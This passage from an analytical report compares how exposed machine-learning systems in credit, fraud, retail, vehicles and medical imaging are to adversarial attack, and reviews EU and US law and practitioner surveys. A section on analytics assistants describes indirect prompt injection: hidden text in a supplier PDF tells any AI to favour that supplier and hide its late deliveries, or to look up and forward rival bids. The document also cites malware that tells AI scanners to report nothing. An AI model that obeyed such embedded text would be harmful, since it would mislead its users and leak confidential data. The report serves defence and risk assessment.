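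More recent models have the same weakness. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and TabPFNv2, a model pre-trained on synthetic tables. On the Lending Club data, XGBoost correctly classified 67.9 per cent of the cases whose classification the attacker wanted to change before the attack, and 10.3 per cent after it. TabPFNv2 fell from 59.7 to 9.0 per cent.

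Hiding the weights gave little protection if the attacker chose a good surrogate. Examples computed on VIME reduced XGBoost to 10.2 per cent, as low as the direct attack, whereas those computed on STG left it at 58.5 per cent. However, Djilani and colleagues' surrogates used the lender's own kind of data, which an outsider may lack. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates often above 95 per cent for an attack that uses only a model's decisions, on data that included credit-card approvals.

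These tests allow larger changes to the input than is usual in image research. Djilani and colleagues allowed a total distance of 0.5 between the original and altered inputs. If each field runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one field by half its range, whereas the best-known image tests allow a change of about 3 per cent per pixel. The results show that the models are fragile, but they do not show that an applicant could make such a change without a lender asking for evidence.

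*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) limited its attacks on 396,030 Lending Club loans to fields an applicant might influence, such as income and card debt. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. Both FGSM and PGD reduced the AUC of logistic regression from 0.904 to 0.862, and the model predicted about 7 per cent fewer defaults. The effect was much smaller than in the earlier studies, although the measures differ.

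Random corruption, which pushed some values to their extremes, did about as much damage as the attack, leaving the three models tested with AUCs between 0.855 and 0.864. Faulty records can therefore harm a credit model as much as deliberate manipulation. This doesn't show that chance is as efficient as an attacker, because the corrupted values moved further than the attack allowed. The attack made risky applicants look safer, while corruption made the models predict more defaults, which would deny some honest applicants a loan.

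Adversarial training raised AUC on attacked data to about 0.95 or more, well above the original 0.904 on unaltered data. Altered applications shouldn't be easier to classify than unaltered ones, so the model had probably learned to recognise traces of the attack. It might lose much of the benefit if an attacker used another method.

### Card payments and the cost of a failed attempt

Someone using a stolen card can choose the amount, and usually the shop and the time, but can't change the card's history. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides each transaction into fields the thief controls, fields the thief knows, such as the type of card, and fields the thief can't see. The unseen fields include averages and counts from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. A payment of €400 may be normal for one cardholder and highly unusual for another, and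 the thief may not know which is true of the stolen card.

A card thief can test a fraud-detection model only by attempting real payments, and a failed attempt may get the card blocked. A query attack that needs 1,000 attempts is practical against many image services but would use up a thief's cards long before it finished. The model may also change while the thief is learning to evade it.

FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that have worked. For each card, the program reads the known fields, chooses values for those it can control and submits the payment. It counts an accepted payment as a success and adjusts its future choices accordingly. Lunghi and colleagues report that the attack was effective on three datasets and against two detection systems. The experiments used stored or simulated data, so they don't show how many cards a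 criminal would lose in practice.

The thief has one advantage over someone attacking a picture, because investigators examine only the most suspicious payments. A strange payment that gets a low score will probably never reach a person. Cartella and colleagues had tried to avoid changing fields that staff usually check, but Lunghi and colleagues argue that passing the automatic check is enough. Staff at the Luxembourg bank likewise reviewed rejected overdrafts and let the model approve the rest.

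A thief with suitable data could train a surrogate model. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that transactions altered using gradients also worked against card-fraud models that don't use gradients. But labelled payment records are hard to obtain, and criminals who can steal them may have more profitable uses for them.

### From sales records to an order

At a typical retailer, tills record each sale, and a database adds them up by week. The model combines these totals with prices, holidays and planned promotions to produce a forecast. A planner or an ordering program then uses the forecast to decide how much to buy. The table compares this process with the two financial models.

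| | Credit score | Payment-fraud score | Demand forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write data at run time? | The applicant, for some fields | The person paying, for amount, shop and time | The firm's staff and systems; customers only by buying or returning goods |
| Who sees the output? | The applicant learns the decision | The person paying learns whether the payment went through | Mainly the firm's planners |
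| Who gains from an error? | A risky applicant | A thief | Rarely an outsider, sometimes a supplier |
| How soon does an error show? | Often after months | Often within days or weeks | Usually within days or weeks, as empty shelves or unsold stock |
| Who can overrule the model? | Loan staff | Investigators, for flagged payments | A planner, before the order goes out |

Suppose a shop forecasts next week's sales from the past four weeks, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, starting with the most recent. If the shop sells 100 units every week, the forecast is 100. An outsider who wants to raise it to 110 has to buy 25 extra units in the latest week, and the shop keeps the money. Lowering the forecast is harder, because the outsider has to return goods in bulk or stop other people from buying.

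An ordinary stock shortage can distort a forecast more than an attack does. If the product runs out early in the week, the tills may record only 20 sales. The forecast then falls to 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 68, although demand hasn't changed. If the shop orders only 68 units, the shelf will empty again. A planner can prevent this by marking the week as a stock shortage.

Drift, a lasting change in the conditions the model learned from, causes a different error. If a rival opens next door and weekly demand halves to 50, the next four weekly forecasts are 80, 65, 55 and 50, so this simple model recovers by itself. A model that has learned how sales depend on price and season may stay wrong until someone retrains it.

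Forecasting models are technically vulnerable to adversarial changes in their input data. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six pre-trained forecasting models on data that included sales. Small computed changes to past values could reverse a predicted trend, scale it up or make it drift. Changes to the most recent values tended to have the largest effect. In *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026), altering fewer than 10 per cent of time steps multiplied the forecast error by up to 2.42.

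Those attackers could alter the data on its way to the model, but with that access to a retailer's systems they could usually change the order itself or steal customer records without computing an adversarial input. Attacking the forecast would make more sense for someone with legitimate access. A manager whose bonus depends on beating the forecast might enter low expectations, and a supplier who provides the promotion calendar might exaggerate a campaign to get a larger order. Ordinary remedies include access controls, records of who changed what, and limits on automatic orders.

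Standard analytics is therefore usually a poor target, because outsiders have little access and little to gain, and because the firm can soon compare each forecast with actual sales. Data errors and drift are more likely causes of failure, since they happen without an attacker. This ranking is based on opportunity and motive rather than measured rates, because direct counts of failures from either attacks or data problems in deployed forecasting systems are hard to find. Not every data problem causes harm. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN stayed stable when researchers added noise, correlated fields and wrong labels to synthetic tables.

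### When the person scored supplies the data

The ranking fails when an analytics model is used to make decisions about people who can influence its input. A churn score, for instance, estimates how likely a customer is to leave. If only the marketing team sees the score, customers have no reason to manipulate it. But if the firm uses the same model to automatically send discounts to customers with high scores, some will discover that they can get an offer by opening the cancellation page and waiting.

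Personalised pricing has the same problem. If appearing less wealthy or less eager lowers the price, a buyer can delete cookies, switch devices or leave goods in the basket. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) studies pricing rules meant to discourage such manipulation. When the seller's estimates were less accurate, the rules discouraged manipulation less and the seller fell further short of the best possible result.

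Sellers on an online marketplace can influence recommendations with fake clicks, purchases or reviews. This is evasion if the model uses the activity as input when it ranks products, and poisoning if the activity changes the model when it is next trained. Either way, the seller earns money from a higher ranking and can see the result by searching for the product.

In applicant screening, the candidate writes nearly everything the model reads. Candidates can copy phrases from the job advertisement into a CV, much as spammers add words typical of legitimate email to their messages. An interviewer can later expose a false claim, which limits the gain, but an honest candidate whom the model rejected never reaches the interview. A trick may work on many employers if they use the same screening software.

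Insurance claimants describe the loss themselves and often upload photographs whose exact pixels they control, and a successful attack can bring immediate payment. They could in principle compute a faint perturbation that raises a damage estimate, but editing the picture to show a larger dent is easier and could also deceive a human assessor. The risk is highest for small claims that the insurer pays automatically. Random inspections help because a claimant can't avoid them by lowering the claim's fraud score.

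### Analytics assistants that read outside documents

Many firms now let staff question their data through an assistant built on a large language model. If the assistant reads only the firm's own sales tables, outsiders have almost as little access to it as they do to the forecast. But if it also reads supplier emails, customer reviews, CVs or web pages, outsiders can try to manipulate it with an indirect prompt injection in any of these.

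A buyer might ask an AI assistant to compare proposals from three suppliers. One supplier has hidden an instruction in its PDF, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to describe it as the most reliable and leave out its late deliveries. The buyer can't see the instruction, but it is in the text extracted for the model. If the model follows it, the buyer gets a biased comparison that looks like routine analysis. The supplier can do this without gradients, a surrogate model or knowledge of the model's weights.

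The possible damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its user, but one that can also query the firm's databases and send email might follow an instruction to look up rival bids and forward them. A sentence in a customer review could have the same effect if the assistant reads the review while it has access to confidential tables.

Like the text hidden in malware, these attacks don't have to work every time, because a supplier can add a hidden sentence to every proposal with almost no effort. Removing invisible text helps against the simplest version, but an attacker can also put the instruction in visible text deep in a long proposal.

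Limiting the assistant's access protects the firm more reliably. The firm can have the assistant read outside documents in a separate step that has no access to databases or email and passes on only specified facts, such as a price and a delivery date. A document can still contain a false price, but it can't give the assistant any new access. An employee can also check the original document before approving actions that cost money or reveal data.

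An assistant can also expose an otherwise isolated forecast to attack. If a retailer lets the assistant adjust next week's order after reading news reports and supplier messages, anyone who can publish a web page or send an email may be able to influence that order, even though the forecasting model and the sales records are unchanged.

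## What law and standards require in each sector

A retailer has no specific legal duty to protect its sales forecasts from manipulated inputs. Carmakers must assess the risk of attacks on their vehicles, but the rules that require this don't mention AI. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples, but its duty to guard against them doesn't start until December 2027. The Act also leaves cars largely to vehicle law and exempts models that detect financial fraud.

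### Cybersecurity approval for cars

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity rules for vehicles. UNECE's vehicle rules apply in the EU, Britain and many other countries, but not in the United States. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

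A vehicle manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has processes for finding and managing cyber risks. It also needs approval for each vehicle type. The approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests some of the security measures, concentrating on the highest risks.

The regulation doesn't mention altered road signs or adversarial examples. It covers them only through the "exhaustive risk assessment" that manufacturers must carry out, which has to address a list of known threats and "any other relevant risk". The list includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. The listed remedies are controls on remote access and measures against unauthorised access, which don't help against a sticker on a public sign because the attacker doesn't need access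 to the car. For falsified driving data, the regulation suggests comparing several sources of information, which would be more useful against altered signs. If a listed remedy doesn't fit the risk, the manufacturer must find another.

The regulation probably covers sticker attacks, because it defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an incident that may result in harm, and it already lists manipulated sensor information. A manufacturer could still argue that a sticker isn't a cyber threat, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and a sticker leaves every component intact. The regulation also sets no test for such attacks and no maximum success rate, so one manufacturer could drive past printed patches at night while another only explained why it considered the attack unlikely.

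The duties that continue after approval may matter more. Manufacturers must keep the risk assessment current, monitor vehicles on the road, deal with new vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. In published tests, reflective patches hid speed-limit signs from two production cars, and evidence like this should prompt a new assessment. Manufacturers must also record data that helps investigators analyse attacks, although investigators might not be able to tell from a log without camera images that someone had altered a sign.

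### Engineering standards and automated driving

Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, to meet these duties. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, writes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely onto the standard. It is a general method for managing cyber risk, not specific to machine learning. Engineers rate how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is, for example by the time, expertise, equipment and opportunity it requires. Putting a sticker on a road sign needs little equipment, and the opportunity is almost unlimited. The sticker may take considerable expertise to design but much less to copy.

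ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI safety in road vehicles. Its stated scope covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but does not mention adversarial inputs. Engineers can use it to reduce errors caused by dirty or faded signs. If a firm's safety team works from this standard and its security team from a separate security standard, each may assume that the other team is handling deliberately altered signs.

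Fully automated vehicles need a further approval in the EU, under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). This approval limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, which also limited how many cars could share a flaw. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reproduces the Commission's reasons for lifting the limit, starting with automated valet parking.

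UNECE members adopted a broader set of rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. An altered sign would be one of the hazards to consider. This approach suits attacks on cars because it concerns the behaviour of the whole system. The rules, now numbered UN Regulation 185, cannot take effect before the end of 2026 because governments have six months to object. A country that objects in time will not have to apply them.

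### The AI Act's duty on adversarial examples

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", the developer must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples or model evasion", as well as data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. A separate paragraph of the article covers errors and faults that arise without an attacker.

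The Article gives no perturbation budget, test method or minimum accuracy under attack. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks, and technical standards should supply the detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, identifies shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack. A borrower who types a false salary into the lender's form is authorised to use the form and arguably exploits no vulnerability in the model. Someone who searches for a combination of false answers that the model handles badly looks more like an attacker, although both may get the same loan.

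Developers had expected these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. For cars and machinery, most of the duties do not apply directly.

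The new duties also don't apply to later units of a type of system that a developer lawfully put on the market before its start date, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A lender could therefore go on using a fragile credit model launched in November 2027. A major redesign to make the model more robust might bring it under the full set of rules, which gives the lender a reason to put off the work. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

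### Why cars are mostly outside it

Motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act, which lists products with their own approval systems. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to these products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, Article 109 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The Commission last amended its automated-driving rules in March 2026, before this obligation began to apply on 27 July 2026. The European Union expects vehicle law to include corresponding requirements "in due course", but has set no deadline.

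The same reform moved machinery, including many industrial robots, to Section B, but on firmer terms. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These requirements must reflect those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. A robot arm that handles the wrong object because of a printed patch may therefore come under a specific EU rule before a car that misreads a sign does.

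### Credit scoring is covered, fraud detection is not

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Developers of some listed systems can avoid this classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile individuals, including those that produce personal credit scores, do not qualify for this exemption.

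The Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the fraud exception applies when a system's main intended purpose is detecting fraud. Anti-money-laundering systems also normally fall outside them, unless the bank also intends to use them to assess creditworthiness. A bank that used one model both to detect false applications and to set credit limits would therefore have to establish which was the main purpose.

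Annex III lists remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, as high-risk, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The usual comparison of a selfie with a passport photo is therefore not high-risk. Searching old selfies for repeated faces, a useful defence against serial fraudsters, is harder to classify. It compares one face with many, but the applicant takes part knowingly, so it may not count as remote identification.

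Malware scanners and number-plate readers have no entry of their own in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the Act's preamble, components used only for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so a scanner that protects a power company doesn't become high-risk for that reason. Antivirus software falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general security law for digital products. Its main duties are due to start on 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also satisfies the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, but the manufacturer's declaration must still cover the protection that Article 15 requires.

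### Liability after 9 December 2026

The new EU Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines who pays after someone is hurt. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law by that date. Cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the cause is a software update or the lack of one needed to keep the product safe.

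Suppose a car ignores a stop sign with a computed sticker on it and injures a pedestrian. If the car was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce the compensation by blaming whoever put up the sticker. A court will presume a defect if the pedestrian shows that the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer may have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, but that would be hard to argue for sign stickers, which researchers have studied openly since 2017.

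Whether the car was defective is a harder question. The manufacturer could argue that no driver, human or automated, is safe from vandals who remove or cover signs. The pedestrian could reply that people can easily read the altered sign, and that a self-driving car should manage what an ordinary driver can. The answer may depend on whether a practical defence existed when the manufacturer sold the car.

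Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A bank that lends to a fraudster, a retailer that orders too much stock and a person whose stolen identity leads only to debts would all have to rely on other law.

### American cars and medical devices

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and don't need approval before selling them. None of these standards is devoted to cybersecurity. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, whether or not an attacker exploits it. In its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, LiDAR spoofing, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false positives in machine learning. The guidance describes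 the attacks on cars better than UN Regulation 155 does, but it is voluntary.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stronger powers over medical devices. Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide security updates, and list the device's software components. The statute doesn't mention adversarial inputs, but the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion among the threats manufacturers should address.

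In the EU, medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so Article 15 will apply directly to high-risk AI in them. The Commission may limit some duties where medical-device law already gives equal protection.

### How the legal ranking differs from exposure

The table compares an outsider's access to each kind of input with the EU rules that apply.

| System | Can outsiders shape the input? | Does Article 15 apply? | Other EU rules |
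|---|---|---|---|
| Car cameras | Yes, from the roadside | Not directly | UN Regulation 155 |
| Malware scanner | Yes, the whole file | No | Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 |
| Payment-fraud model | Yes, several fields | No | General IT-security rules for finance |
| One-to-one face check at a bank | Yes, the selfie and document | No | General IT-security rules for finance |
| CV screening | Yes, nearly everything | From December 2027 | Data-protection law |
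| Credit score | Some fields | From December 2027 | General IT-security rules for finance |
| AI in a medical device | Rarely | From August 2028, if high-risk | Medical-device law |
| Demand forecast | Hardly at all | No | None specific |

The two rankings agree on CV screening and demand forecasts but differ sharply on a bank's models. From December 2027, a bank must protect a new credit model against adversarial examples, but the AI Act doesn't require the same for its fraud model, which thieves test with stolen cards. Annex III mainly reflects how a wrong decision can harm the person being judged. A bad credit score can prevent someone from getting a loan or a home, even if the model is rarely attacked.

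This arrangement is defensible because a bank that loses money to fraud already has a motive to improve its fraud model, whereas a rejected borrower can't make the bank improve its credit model. The argument is weaker for face checks, because much of the harm can fall on people outside the bank. It doesn't hold for cars, because the people at risk include pedestrians and the general duty to assess risks leaves a great deal to the manufacturer's discretion.

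None of these laws imposes a specific duty on adversarial inputs for most standard analytics. General rules still apply. For example, if a churn model uses customers' personal data, EU data-protection law requires the firm to keep that data secure. And if a firm starts using its forecasting software to rank job applicants or evaluate employees' performance, the software falls under Annex III, even if the underlying mathematics stays the same.

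## Why relevance differs between sectors

Legal duties are a poor guide to where attacks are likely, as the AI Act's different treatment of a bank's credit and fraud models shows. A firm can judge its exposure better by asking six questions about each model:

- Who can change the input while the model is running?
- What do they gain if the model errs?
- Can they see whether an attempt worked?
- How much does one error cost, and can anyone undo it?
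- What else might catch the error?
- How many copies of the model share the weakness?

The first three answers mainly affect how many people try an attack and how long they keep trying. The other three affect how much damage the attack does.

| | Who can change the input | Their gain | Do they see the result? | Loss per error | Second check | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Anyone near the road | Usually none | Sometimes, by watching cars | From a needless stop to a death | Tracking, other sensors, sometimes a driver | A fleet or model line |
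| Roadside cameras | The driver | Privacy, an unpaid toll or escape | Rarely | Usually one missing record | Other cameras, police officers | A whole network |
| Malware and phishing filters | Anyone who can send a file or link | Money or access to a network | Often | From a nuisance to a lasting breach | Other filters, analysts, the recipient | All customers, until the next update |
| Face checks | The applicant | An account or a benefit | Yes | Often thousands of dollars, partly recoverable | Document and device checks, staff | All clients of one supplier |
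| Credit and fraud scores | The applicant or card user, for some fields | A loan or goods | Yes, the decision | One loan or payment, partly recoverable | Outside records, investigators | Usually one lender, more with a bought-in score |
| Standard analytics | The firm's own staff and systems | Rarely anything for outsiders | Rarely | Unsold or missing stock, correctable in later orders | A planner, then actual sales | Usually one firm |

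Making someone else's car miss a stop sign earns an attacker no money, so the likely attackers are people who want to hurt someone, embarrass a company or make a political point, like the activists who stopped driverless cars with traffic cones. There are probably far fewer of them than there are fraudsters, but the risk is high because a single successful attack can kill someone.

Attackers fully control what they send to malware and phishing filters and have a strong financial motive, but most missed messages do limited damage because other defences remain and the supplier can update the filter within days. Roadside cameras also face people with access and a motive, but a successful attack usually loses the camera's owner only one record.

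The number of deployed copies of a model matters only if an attack can reach them. A criminal can email one altered file to a million people in an afternoon, while a sticker affects only the cars that pass it. Software shared across a fleet is a greater risk when someone publishes a pattern that others can print and put up elsewhere.

### Two expected-loss estimates

Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, describe risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its estimated impact. They warn that security teams often lack the metrics and test data to put numbers on it, and that machine learning makes this harder. Invented numbers can still show which unknowns matter most. The calculation is

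expected loss = attempts × system-level success × average loss per success

**Every figure in the two examples below is an assumption**, chosen for illustration and not taken from any company.

Suppose people alter 20 signs or stretches of road a year in a robotaxi operator's area, and 50 of its cars pass each one before someone removes it. That makes 1,000 attempts. In 1 per cent of them, the car does something wrong. One in 100 of these errors injures someone and costs the operator $50 million in compensation and lost business, while each of the others costs $1,000. The average loss per success is then about $501,000, and the expected loss is

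1,000 × 0.01 × $501,000 ≈ $5.0 million a year

For the demand forecast, suppose an employee or supplier tries to distort it twice a year, 20 per cent of attempts lead to a wrong order, and each wrong order costs the retailer $20,000:

2 × 0.20 × $20,000 = $8,000 a year

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Assumed range | Expected loss a year |
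|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis: cars passing an altered scene | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | $0.5m to $50m |
| Robotaxis: system-level success | 1% | 0.1% to 20% | $0.5m to $100m |
| Robotaxis: share of errors that injure someone | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | $0.5m to $25m |
| Robotaxis: cost of an injury crash | $50m | $5m to $5bn | $0.5m to $500m |
| Forecast: attempts | 2 | 0.1 to 20 | $400 to $80,000 |
| Forecast: system-level success | 20% | 5% to 80% | $2,000 to $32,000 |
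| Forecast: loss per wrong order | $20,000 | $2,000 to $100,000 | $800 to $40,000 |

The cost of an injury crash affects the robotaxi result most. Its range is wide because the operator might only pay compensation and a fine, or might lose its permits, as Cruise did. The attack's system-level success rate has the second-largest effect. In tests on production cars, it ranged from about 7 per cent for older stickers to 97 per cent for false speed-limit posters, but those tests measured whether the car recognised a sign correctly, not whether it then drove dangerously.

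The forecast depends most on the number of attempts, which depends on who has access. If the retailer let an AI assistant change orders after reading supplier emails, attempts might rise from 2 to 200 a year, and the expected loss would be $800,000. Without such an assistant, ordinary errors are likely to cost more than attacks. If stock shortages and faulty records spoil 500 orders a year at $200 each, the loss is $100,000.

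Robotaxi losses would also vary widely from year to year. These assumptions imply one injury crash every ten years on average, so most years would cost almost nothing and a few would cost at least $50 million. Because the cars share software, an attack may work on many of them or on none, which would concentrate the crashes in even fewer years. A company that could easily pay the average of $5 million every year might not survive one of those years.

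If all four robotaxi assumptions are set at the low end of their ranges, robotaxis rank below forecasts, with an expected loss of about $600 a year compared with $8,000. The case for treating vehicles as high-risk therefore depends more on how bad a single failure could be than on any reliable estimate of the average loss.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which one attack would affect their organisation most. Poisoning received ten answers, adversarial examples two, and adversarial examples in the physical world none. The researchers suggest physical attacks may have been absent because none of the organisations had products such as cars or drones, so the interviews provide little evidence about the sector where these attacks matter most. Of the 25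 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced. Of these, 24 said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of their descriptions clearly concerned attacks on machine learning, and three of those concerned evasion. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. The respondents doubted that anyone had caused these errors on purpose, so even people close to a failure may be unable to tell whether it was an attack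 or a mistake.

In the same survey, 11 of the respondents who considered evasion irrelevant said attackers couldn't reach the input, 10 pointed to how their firm used the model, and 7 doubted that anyone would have a motive. These reasons largely match the first two of the six questions. Only 15 respondents worked at IT security companies, but they rated evasion as more relevant than the others did, which fits the constant attacks on their products.

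In their second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners about who could access their training data, inputs, weights and outputs. Outsiders could not query the model in 48.1 per cent of cases. They had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, in only 4.1 per cent, and the conditions for a black-box attack applied in 34.6 per cent.

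Firms that allowed queries tended to allow either very few or an unlimited number. About 16 per cent of respondents reported a limit below 100 and a similar share reported no limit, while only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet eight of the 11 query attacks the researchers compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Many published attacks would therefore fail against a firm with a strict limit, but a firm with no limit allows more queries than they need.

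These figures don't show that half of all deployed models are safe, because respondents could report only the forms of access they knew about, and fewer than one in ten worked in the automotive sector. A car's camera captures whatever strangers put beside the road, whether or not the manufacturer lets anyone query the model. The researchers also found no significant link between practitioners' security knowledge and the access their firms gave to outsiders. They suggest that other factors, such as the application or the business model, may explain that access.

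The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller than the other three. It questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a machine-learning background was not linked to greater concern. These results are only suggestive because the survey made several comparisons among so few people. None of the four surveys gives attack rates by sector.

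### What incident databases record

Public databases collect cases that surveys may miss. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue run by the American research non-profit MITRE, labels each case as an incident or an exercise. In a set of 40 case studies, 12 are incidents and 28 are exercises. Only three of the incidents involved an attempt to evade a model at run time. Most involved other problems, such as poisoned chatbots, tampered software packages and hijacked computers.

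The most expensive case was in Shanghai, where two people hijacked a camera feed to get past the tax office's face check, then sent false invoices through the tax system. They started in 2018 and collected $77 million. The second case involved a man who used wigs and forged licences. The third was a malware prototype that contained instructions for AI security tools to report no malware, but they didn't work on the models that researchers tested.

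All the attacks in this set that researchers computed or refined against a detection model were exercises. They include the Cylance and Proofpoint bypasses, an attack by Kaspersky's researchers on one of the company's own malware detectors, and a physical attack by MITRE's testers on a commercial face-identification service. ATLAS continues to add both tests and crimes. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes a case where testers at the vendor iProov used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass a mobile identity check in a test environment.

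ATLAS also rates how far each technique has progressed toward real use, and MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes a filter that helps users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The technique "Evade AI Model" is rated "Realized", but it includes deepfakes that fool a model, so the rating does not by itself prove that criminals use adversarial examples. Developing one's own adversarial attacks is a separate technique with the lower rating "Demonstrated".

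The AI Incident Database is much larger but harder to use for this purpose. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports that it held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. Contributors inconsistently fill in the optional fields for the affected sector and the attacker's intent, so a count by sector would be unreliable. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents. Events that attract public attention, such as car crashes, are therefore more likely to appear than bank losses that get little publicity.

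### A test case: medical imaging

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 that billing gives insiders a motive to attack medical imaging models. As in standard analytics, strangers have no access to the input, because a hospital's scanner produces the image and its staff pass it to the model. But in the United States, a doctor or hospital may have to show an insurer that a treatment was necessary. If the insurer uses a model to check the scan, the people who send the file also profit from the model's answer.

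This use looks even more exposed on the other questions. The sender controls the exact pixels and learns the result when the insurer pays or refuses. The insurer can recover the money if it discovers the fraud, but a false finding in a patient's record might lead to unnecessary treatment. A radiologist or a comparison with an earlier scan could reveal the change, unless the insurer's system approves claims without human review. Many insurers may also use the same supplier's model.

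Based on these answers, the risk depends more on how an organisation uses a model than on the kind of image or the model's design. A model that approves payments carries a risk similar to that of face checks, while the same model used only to help a radiologist carries a risk much closer to that of a demand forecast.

Evidence that anyone has used evasion attacks on medical images to commit fraud is weak. None of the 40 ATLAS cases concerns medical images. Healthcare was the largest sector in the survey of 139 practitioners, with 18 respondents, but none of the survey's three reports of evasion came from medical imaging. This is limited reassurance, because a successful fraud would look like an ordinary claim. Still, a dishonest provider has easier methods, such as sending another patient's scan or billing for a more expensive procedure, and these could also deceive a human reviewer.

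### How serious is the threat?

Some researchers and practitioners consider the threat overrated because so few computed attacks have appeared outside research. Apruzzese and colleagues found none in the AI Incident Database, and the ATLAS cases show the same pattern. Grosse and colleagues, who surveyed 271 practitioners, suggest one reason is that few firms give outsiders the access that many academic attacks assume. On this view, a company should spend its money on the attacks and errors it already sees.

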